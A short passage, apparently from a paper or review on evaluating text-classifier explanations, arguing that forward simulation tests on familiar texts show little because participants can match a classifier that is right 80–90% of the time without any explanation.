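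However, when the words are this familiar, people can often predict the classifier's decision without any explanation. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) reports that people could solve the task in its forward simulation test by themselves. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used 20 news articles and 20 beer reviews, chosen so that the classifiers classified 80% to 90% of them correctly. A participant who ignored the explanations and gave the right class every time would match a classifier on 16 to 18 texts out of 20. Only the two to four texts that the classifier gets wrong can show whether the highlighted words taught the participant anything about it.
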